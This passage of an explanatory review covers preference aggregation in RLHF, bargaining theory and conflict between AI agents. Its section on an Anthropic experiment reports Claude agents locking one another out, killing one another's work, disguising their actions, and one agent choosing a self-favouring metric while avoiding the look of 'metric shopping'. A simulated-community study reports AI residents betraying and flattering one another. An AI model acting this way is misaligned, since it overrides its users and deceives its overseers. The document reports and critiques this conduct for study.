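Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by a method's *distortion*, the best average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves. They take the worst case over all populations in which every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1. Users' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with differences in utility multiplied by β. The larger β is, the more consistently users choose what they prefer.

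If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β).

This is about 1.08 for β = 1, 2.5 for β = 5 and 5 for β = 10. More reliable choices therefore make the worst case worse, because they reveal less about how strongly people feel.

The proof uses a population like this one, with β = 5. For about 20 per cent of users, one special answer is worth 1 and all others are worth 0. For the remaining 80 per cent, the special answer is worth 0 and each of the others is worth 0.1. The special answer has an average utility of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for any other. But the two groups' choices cancel out, so users split 50–50 on every comparison, and the data cannot be used to identify the special answer, however many users take part. When there are many answers, a method can do little better than pick at random, which achieves about two fifths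 of the possible welfare.

RLHF does worse than this limit. Even when the model can change freely, RLHF's distortion is at least about β for large β, twice the minimum. When a penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. This can happen when raters mostly compare answers a and b with a popular answer c that the model hardly ever gives. The reward model fits the comparisons with c well but may get the order of a and b wrong. Because the penalty keeps the model away from c, it has to choose between a and b, where the reward model is least accurate.

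This exponential loss depends on how developers collect the comparisons. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards. If both answers in each comparison come from the original model, distortion grows only in proportion to β. All these bounds describe the worst possible population, and a typical one may lose much less.

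Collecting more data from each rater may be the easiest improvement. If each rater makes only one comparison, an indifferent population looks exactly like one evenly split between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater can be enough to tell the two apart, under mild assumptions about how preferences are structured. The time a rater takes to decide also partly indicates how strongly they feel.

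### Keeping the disagreement in the reward

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is a reward model that gives each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single score. A wide distribution indicates that people disagree about the answer or judged it under conflicting instructions. The developer can then rank answers by a cautious score, such as the value that only 1 per cent of the distribution falls below.

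They tested this on a dataset in which half the comparisons recorded which answer was more helpful and the other half recorded which was less harmful. The data given to the reward model didn't include which criterion each comparison used. They then measured how often the reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

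| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, both, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distribution alone made the reward model slightly worse. The improvement came from the caution, which cut the failure rate by almost half compared with the single score but lowered accuracy by two points. Caution suits harmful requests, where one serious objection ought to count for a lot. On matters of taste or politics, though, the same rule would give any small group with a strong dislike something close to a veto.

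### Protecting the worst-off group

Another approach records which group each rater belongs to and trains the model for whichever group is doing worst. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) lists two such methods, MaxMin-RLHF and Group Robust Preference Optimization. The second repeatedly gives more weight to the group whose choices the model fits worst.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out a weakness in this method. Suppose one group's members disagree so much among themselves that no model can bring its error below 0.6, while another group has an error of 0.5 that could fall to 0.2. The method concentrates on the first group, where no improvement is possible, and its objective does not reward reducing the second group's error.

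Protecting the worst-off can also greatly reduce total welfare. If such a method were applied to the drivers' payoffs and couldn't randomize, it would select the traffic jam, where the worse-off driver gets 3, over a split, where the worse-off driver gets 2.

### Doing without a single reward

Some methods, such as Nash learning from human feedback, don't fit a reward function. Two policies compete to produce the answer that raters prefer, and the goal of training is an equilibrium of this constant-sum game. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* that, leaving aside the penalty for changing the model, the equilibrium policy's answers are guaranteed to win at least half the time against those of any other policy.

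Nash learning helps when majority preferences form a cycle. If a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. A reward function fitted to these rankings can only give all three the same score, so the model keeps choosing among them as it did before training. Nash learning trains the model to give each answer a third of the time.

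Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning has the lowest distortion any method can guarantee from one comparison per user, even when the model must stay close to its original behaviour. But it still follows majorities. In the example with 60 and 40 per cent, it always gives A, which 40 per cent of raters rank last, whereas Borda count picks B, which everyone ranks first or second. With 51 consistent raters against 49, it also gives A every time. The drivers' two splits and their traffic jam all tie against one another, so Nash learning does not favour either split over the jam.

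Brodkey and colleagues also describe a method that gives each group's favourite answer in proportion to the group's size and limits what people can gain by misreporting their preferences. If 49 of 100 raters preferred B, it would give B almost half the time.

### Different answers for different users

Developers can often give different answers to people who want different ones. Brodkey and colleagues designed a method that learns one policy for many overlapping groups, such as older users and coffee experts. It keeps a separate mix of answers for each group and gives each user a blend of the mixes for the groups they belong to. The method is meant to serve each group nearly as well as the best single mix for that group would.

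They tested it on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They trained the method on only one simulated comparison per person and measured welfare using the ratings of people left out of training. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 personas and rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" The table gives the distortion for the worst-served group. A value of 1.28 means the best single mix for that group would have given its members 28 per cent more welfare.

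| Method | Coffees | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that depends on the user's groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| The same method without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning, one mix for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| No training, every option equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee test, training on the whole population raised average welfare at the expense of several groups, and left the worst-served group worse off than serving coffee at random. Random choice did badly in the second test partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong. The coffee result is better evidence about people, since the second test used a language model playing personas, which may exaggerate or understate people's differences. The researchers also chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at part of the data, so groups chosen without seeing the data might gain less.

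The method needs to know each user's groups, and small groups need a lot of data. For the same accuracy, a group that makes up 1 per cent of users requires ten times as many comparisons in total as one that makes up 10 per cent. Adding more groups requires little extra data. Distortion can approach 1 for a group whose members share a favourite answer. Halpern and colleagues also mention that a model fitted to each user may narrow what that user reads and reinforce what they already believe.

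A model must also behave consistently before anyone can steer it to a particular set of values. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested nine frontier models on three workplace dilemmas, each worded five ways with the same morally relevant facts. Rewording alone changed how often a model took a given action by up to 99 percentage points. No model was consistent across all three dilemmas.

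Personalisation works for coffee because one person's cup doesn't affect anyone else's. It wouldn't help the two drivers, whose personalised assistants would both recommend the Autobahn.

### The cost of reaching agreement

People and AI systems could talk until they agree, instead of having their conflicting judgements combined. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) calculates how much communication this takes. Its model has N agents, including both people and AI systems, and M objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. Each objective gives every possible situation a score from 0 to 1. The agents have different information and, unlike in Aumann's theorem, may start from different priors, so they expect different scores.

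The agents exchange messages until, for every objective and every pair of agents, the two expected scores differ by at most ε with probability greater than 1 − δ. Here ε is the largest difference we tolerate, and δ is the chance we tolerate of exceeding it.

Nayebi proves that in some cases any method of communicating needs a number of bits that grows at least as fast as

M × N² × log(1/ε).

Doubling the number of objectives doubles this amount, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Making the precision ten times finer, by reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01, only doubles it. The bound holds no matter how rational the agents are or how fast they can compute.

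For one natural class of methods, in which agents first reach a common prior and no message changes their beliefs too abruptly, the bound rises to M × N² × (Dν + log(1/ε)). Here ν measures how far apart the priors are, and D is the number of possible situations. D can be enormous, because 30 yes-or-no facts describe about a billion situations. Agreement is still always possible in principle, and Nayebi gives a procedure that reaches it in at most on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages. Doubling the number of agents multiplies the second term by 128.

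Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that people should agree on a short list of objectives. The first bound only partly supports this. If we ignore its unknown constant, 100 agents with 1,000 objectives and an ε of 0.01 need only about 66 million bits, or 8 megabytes. For 8 billion people, the same formula gives about 4 × 10²³ bits. The number of people who must all agree therefore affects the total more than the length of the list does, and letting a small group of representatives agree on the scores would remove far more bits than dropping objectives. The case for a short list is stronger when D is large, since each objective then adds many bits.

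Like Aumann's theorem, these results concern differences in belief. The agents already have the same objectives and only need to agree on what scores to expect, so the bounds do not cover conflicts like the one between the two drivers.

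## Bargaining failure and conflict

Agents that want incompatible things still have a reason not to fight, because fighting uses up some of what they are fighting over. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that the central puzzle about war is why two sides that both expect losses from fighting don't avoid them by agreeing beforehand on a division that reflects their chances of winning.

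### The range of possible deals

Suppose two states, North and South, both want a territory worth 100. If they fight, North has a 60 per cent chance of winning all of it, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 10. North therefore expects 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and South expects 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. These add up to 80, while a peaceful division shares out the full 100. Any division that gives North more than 50 and less than 70 is better than war for both.

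In general, if North wins with probability p and the costs of war are c₁ for North and c₂ for South, as fractions of the prize, both prefer peace whenever North's share lies between

p − c₁ and p + c₂.

The width of this range is the total cost of fighting. If the territory became ten times as valuable and the costs stayed the same, the range would shrink from 20 per cent of the territory to 2 per cent. Wanting the same thing very badly therefore leaves less room for a deal, but does not rule one out.

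The result holds only if neither side likes gambling for its own sake. Diminishing returns widen the range of divisions that both sides prefer to war. If each side's utility is the square root of its share, a 60 per cent chance of 100 is worth as much to North as a certain 36, and South's 40 per cent chance is worth as much to it as a certain 16. Both sides would therefore be better off with any division that gives North between 36 and 84 than with a war, even if fighting used up and destroyed nothing.

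Fearon also treats each state as a single agent, though he acknowledges that leaders may order a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. If the leaders on both sides suffered none of it and were risk-neutral, the range would shrink to a single point, 60 for North, even though the citizens on each side would still lose 10 by fighting. A conflict can therefore result from agents' objectives omitting part of what their principals care about, as well as from disagreement between the principals.

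### Secrets and bluffs

The deal disappears if the two sides are too confident. If North puts its own chance of winning at 80 per cent, it demands at least 70. If South puts its own chance at 60 per cent, it demands at least 50. No division of 100 can meet both demands. This happens whenever the sum of the two estimates exceeds 100 per cent by more than the total cost of fighting. Here the excess is 40 points and the cost is 20.

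At least one of these estimates must be wrong. Rational agents with the same information would have the same estimate, and North should learn something from South's confidence. Comparing what they know would let them find a deal, but Fearon argues that they don't do so because each side wants good terms as well as peace. Strong and weak states alike gain by exaggerating their strength, so the other side has little reason to believe such claims. And a state that proves its strength by revealing its plans may lose the advantage those plans gave it.

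He illustrates this with the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders thought they were almost certain to win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how far its own army had improved. But the Russians would not have believed Japan if it had merely announced its strength, and explaining how it planned to win would have helped them stop it. Russia refused to make real compromises, and Japan attacked.

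War can also begin when the two sides agree on their chances of winning. Suppose the prize is worth 100, both sides put North's chance at 60 per cent, and war would cost North 10. North doesn't know whether war would cost South 10 or 35, and considers these equally likely. North makes a single demand, which South can accept or fight. South accepts a demand for 70 in either case, but accepts a demand for 95 only if its cost is 35. If South fights, North expects 60 − 10 = 50, so demanding 95 gives North an average of ½ × 95 + ½ × 50 = 72.5. North therefore does better on average by making the larger demand, which leads to war half the time.

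South can't prevent this by stating its costs. It would say 10 whatever they were, so North would learn nothing, just as the owner learns nothing from a roofer who is too biased. South would have to do something that a state with high costs would be unwilling to do, such as mobilising its army. Such signals are credible because they are risky, so they can also make war more likely. In July 1914, Russian diplomats warned that Russia would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and German leaders discounted the warnings.

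Fearon argued that if private information about military strength were often decisive, leaders in a crisis should sometimes infer from an opponent's firmness that their own chances of winning were worse than they had thought. He knew of no clear instance of this, although leaders often revise their opinion of how willing the other side is to fight. Many disagreements about strength may therefore come from poor reasoning rather than private information.

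### Promises that will not be kept

Two sides with no secrets from each other may still fail to settle if one will later have a reason to break the agreement. Suppose North and South have 100 to divide this year and another 100 next year, and the winner of a war this year would get both amounts. North has a 20 per cent chance of winning a war this year and a 60 per cent chance next year.

South expects 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 from attacking now, and North expects 30. Both would do better if South took all 100 this year and 60 next year, for totals of 160 and 40. But next year North will be able to demand 70, because South would then accept 30 rather than fight. North would promise now to take only 40 next year, but nobody can enforce that promise. South can therefore count on no more than 130 from peace, so it attacks.

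Fearon points out that the declining side in such a case fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't fear an attack. The rising side may therefore benefit from limiting its own strength. If North could hold its chance of winning a war next year to 35 per cent, South would get 55 next year and 155 in total, so South would keep the peace. North would get 45, compared with 30 from a war.

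A first-strike advantage creates a similar problem. Suppose North wins 75 per cent of the time if it attacks first and 45 per cent if South does. North then needs at least 65 to refrain from attacking and South needs at least 45, which add up to more than the 100 available. A division of 60 and 40 is still better for both than a war in which they attack at the same time, since neither would then have the advantage of surprise. But each would gain by breaking the agreement before the other does. Repeated meetings don't help as they do with the two drivers, because a side that has been destroyed can't retaliate. Fearon doubts that this mechanism often causes war on its own, since European leaders in 1914 had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. More often it narrows the range of acceptable agreements and makes other problems harder to solve.

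### Prizes that cannot be divided

Two sides can compromise even over a prize that seems indivisible. The dispute that led to the Franco-Prussian War concerned which prince would take the Spanish throne, which can't be split between two princes. In such a dispute, the side that gives way can receive money or a concession on another matter, or the sides can take turns or draw lots. Fearon mentions Mafia bosses who allocated building contracts among their families by lottery, apparently to avoid a war. He concludes that when states fail to create such deals, the obstacle is usually domestic politics, not the nature of the prize.

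A lottery also works only if the loser accepts the result, so the problem of dividing an indivisible prize is partly a problem of commitment. If North and South draw lots for a prize worth 100, with a 60 per cent chance for North, they expect 60 and 40, which is better for both than war. After the draw, however, the loser has nothing and could still expect 50 (if North) or 30 (if South) by fighting. The driver who has lost the coin toss and can still turn onto the Autobahn is in the same position.

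A university lecture, *The Causes of War*, adds the costs of peace to this list. If each side must keep a large army to deter the other, peace also uses up resources. In the original example, fighting leaves the two sides with 80 in total, so peace is no longer better for both once it uses up more than 20.

### Choosing one deal from many

The range shows that a deal is possible, but not which deal the sides should choose. The two drivers, for example, could settle on any payment between 1 and 3. Game theorists have proposed several rules, known as bargaining solutions, for picking a point in such a range. These rules start from the disagreement point, which is what each agent gets if they don't agree.

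The Nash solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, maximises the product of the two agents' gains over the disagreement point:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).

Both drivers get 3 without an agreement. If the driver on the Autobahn pays the other driver t, the driver on the Autobahn gains 3 − t and the other gains t − 1. The product (3 − t)(t − 1) is largest at t = 2, where each driver gains 1 and ends up with 4.

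The Nash solution gives an agent less when disagreement is worse for it. For North and South, the Nash product is (x − 50)(70 − x), where x is North's share, so North gets 60. If war reduced South's payoff by 30 instead of 10, North would get 70, even though its chance of winning would be the same.

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different rule in 1975. It gives each agent the same fraction of the most that agent could gain from any deal the other would accept. Each driver could gain at most 2, so under this rule each gains 1, half the maximum, and the payment is again 2.

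The rules can give different results when the agents' positions are less alike. Suppose two companies share a loading dock and can load only if they follow the same timetable that day. The early timetable is worth 6 to company 1 and 1 to company 2, and the late one is worth 2 to each. If they follow different timetables, both get 0. They may divide the days between the two timetables in any proportion. The table adds two simpler rules. The utilitarian rule maximises the total gain, and the egalitarian rule maximises the smaller gain.

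| Rule | Days on the early timetable | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 100% | 6, 1 |
| Nash | 75% | 5, 1.25 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 57% | 4.29, 1.43 |
| Egalitarian | 0% | 2, 2 |

All four outcomes are Pareto-optimal, and both companies prefer any of them to no agreement. Of the four rules, only the utilitarian and egalitarian ones need a common scale for the companies' payoffs.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules also differ in whether unused options affect the outcome. Suppose a noise regulation limits the early timetable to 75 per cent of days. The Nash solution stays at 75 per cent, because that option is still available. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution falls to 46 per cent, because the most company 1 could get drops from 6 to 5. One can reasonably argue that losing an option nobody would have chosen should not matter, or that company 1 now has less to give up and so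 has a weaker claim.

### Insisting on different kinds of fairness

Agents who all want an agreement can fail to reach one because each insists on a different fairness rule. Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021) call this normative disagreement in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. They consider companies that train AI negotiators separately and deploy them without first agreeing on which rule the negotiators should follow. If company 1's agent always follows the utilitarian rule and company 2's always follows the egalitarian rule, they choose different timetables every day and both get 0. Neither agent is greedy by its own standard, though each company happens to do best under the rule its agent follows.

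Fairness can still rule out some demands. Stastny and colleagues compare two possible agreements, one worth 15 and 10 to the two players and the other worth 1 and 11. The second has a lower total, gives the worse-off player less, and is more unequal, so no rule that treats the players alike would choose it. In symmetric games, where the players could swap positions without changing the possible payoffs, such rules also select the same obvious agreement, which for the two drivers is a fair coin toss. The difficulty arises in asymmetric games like the one at the loading dock.

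To test this, the researchers trained pairs of simple learning agents and then had agents from different pairs play together. Two of the games were social dilemmas with one obvious way to cooperate, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The other two were asymmetric bargaining problems. One was a repeated choice similar to the timetable example. In the other, two players moved around a grid collecting two kinds of coin. They could collect the first kind only by stepping on it together, which gave the highest combined payoff but benefited one player more. Either player could collect the second kind alone. Agents whose objective penalized inequality would let the disadvantaged player take some of these coins as compensation.

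One of the learning methods first computes a joint plan that is best by a chosen standard of fairness. The agent then follows its part of the plan and punishes a partner that departs from it. The researchers gave some agents the utilitarian standard and others a standard that penalised inequality. They scored each result by whichever standard gave the higher score, so an agreement that was ideal under either one received the maximum.

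In the social dilemmas, agents trained separately typically cooperated. In the bargaining problems, they did slightly worse than agents trained together if they followed the same standard of fairness, and much worse if they followed different ones. In the coin game, agents sometimes mistook a partner's different idea of fairness for cheating and punished it. Agents trained with a method that used no explicit standard of fairness had similar trouble, because separate pairs had settled on different agreements during training.

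Stastny and colleagues propose giving each agent a set of acceptable standards. If the partner's behaviour fits another standard in the set, the agent picks one of its standards at random and tries again. It punishes only behaviour that fits no standard in the set. In the experiments, the agents failed to agree only when their sets had no standard in common, and making just one agent flexible was often enough for agreement.

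But a flexible agent is easy to exploit. At the loading dock, an agent that accepts either the utilitarian or the egalitarian rule will end up on the late timetable if its partner accepts only the egalitarian rule. So each company would like its own agent to be rigid and the other's to be flexible, but if both make their agents rigid, they both get 0. Deciding how flexible to make the agents is another bargaining problem. The method also relies on a fixed list of standards and assumes that each agent knows the other's payoffs, which real negotiators have reasons to hide.

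### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic created a conflict between more capable agents in an experiment it published in August 2026. The researchers told three copies of one Claude model to translate the same program, which ran on a shared machine, into three different programming languages. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran the experiment 120 times for each model, for up to four hours each time.

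With every model, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another out, shut down one another's work and disguised what they were doing. The researchers sorted the outcomes into four kinds. A run ended by force if one agent shut the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all agreed to a resolution. The remaining runs never settled.

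About 118 of the 120 runs with Mythos 5 (98 per cent) ended in a truce. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly reached some resolution within two hours. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, the truce came only after one agent had won by force and then undone its actions. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and may use force sooner.

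Several conditions that prevent deals were present. Only one version of the program could run, so the agents couldn't divide the prize. They had administrator rights on the shared machine, so whichever acted first could shut the others out. They also mistook each other for saboteurs at first, when they were only following different instructions. In many of the truces, the agents realised their mistake, apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a person to intervene.

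In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents instead held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. The agent working in Rust proposed a measure it expected to favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Rust agent won, and the other two gave up the translations their users had asked for.

*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, objects that two of the three users got nothing from this agreement and had no say in it. This is a good objection. A deal between North and South is worth making only if each side gets more than it expects from fighting, by its own standard. When agents act for users, the users' standard should apply. A fair contest might meet it, since each user gets some chance of success without the damage of fighting. But if a contest is chosen because one side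 will probably win, the others get much less from it. The users may also have wanted something other than speed. For example, one of them may have needed a language that the rest of the company could read.

An agent that never gave up would not have served its user well either, because a program under constant attack is useless. Asking a person to decide avoids both problems. The commentary recommends rules that the agents can't renegotiate, such as limits on their access, conditions under which they must stop, and a check by the user that the task is finished. Limiting access would also reduce the advantage of acting first.

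The incompatible instructions created the conflict, and the mistaken beliefs probably made it worse. Different underlying values can't have caused it, since three copies of a model give much the same answers when asked what they prefer. Yet different models ended the same conflict very differently, so the agents' dispositions and abilities mattered too. The researchers could have separated these influences by telling the agents about one another's instructions from the beginning in some runs. If the sabotage then disappeared, mistaken beliefs would have been the main cause of the violence, though not of the disagreement.

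The 98 per cent figure doesn't measure how often real conflicts between agents end well. The researchers chose the incompatible tasks and the agents' powers, and all three agents in each run were the same model. A truce may be harder to reach between agents from different developers, because those agents could have different ideas about what a fair contest is.

### Changing the values in a simulated community

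In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the agents' values and kept their situation the same. They simulated a community of 25 residents, each played by the language model GPT-4o. Every day, each resident chose one of three factories to work in and received an equal share of that factory's output. Residents could also explore, send messages, give resources away or attack one another. Those who couldn't cover their daily needs died.

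The researchers used prompts to strengthen or weaken one of the ten basic human values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. The community quickly collapsed without benevolence, or concern for the people one is close to. It also collapsed without security. Strengthening the desire for power kept the population low. Weakening respect for tradition caused a brief boom. Conformity made hardly any difference.

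Some of these effects were abrupt. When the researchers removed benevolence from only some of the residents, the average population changed sharply once about a quarter of residents were affected. When they strengthened the desire for power instead, this happened at about three quarters. They also estimated how far the population could fall from its stable level before it tended to collapse. The margin was 19.0 residents in the unaltered community, 5.4 without benevolence, and 11.2 without the desire for power, so removing an apparently dangerous value also made the community more fragile.

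Residents who share a desire for power are rivals because each wants power for themselves. In the simulation, strengthening this desire was associated with more betrayal, with a correlation of 0.87. Benevolent residents care about others, so they have a reason to help one another when food runs short, but benevolence was also associated with more flattery.

The setting favours benevolence more than many others would. 25 residents needed about 25 units a day. The factories could produce at most 25, and only came close to that when they had many workers. The community therefore started with a shortage, unless merging factories could raise their output. Zhang and colleagues describe the setting as a stress test and don't expect the same results where resources are plentiful or institutions are strong. They used another language model, GPT-5, to label behaviour as betrayal or flattery, and it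 may share some of the residents' biases. A second model, from Mistral, showed similar patterns, but the proportions at which a community collapses depend on the model.
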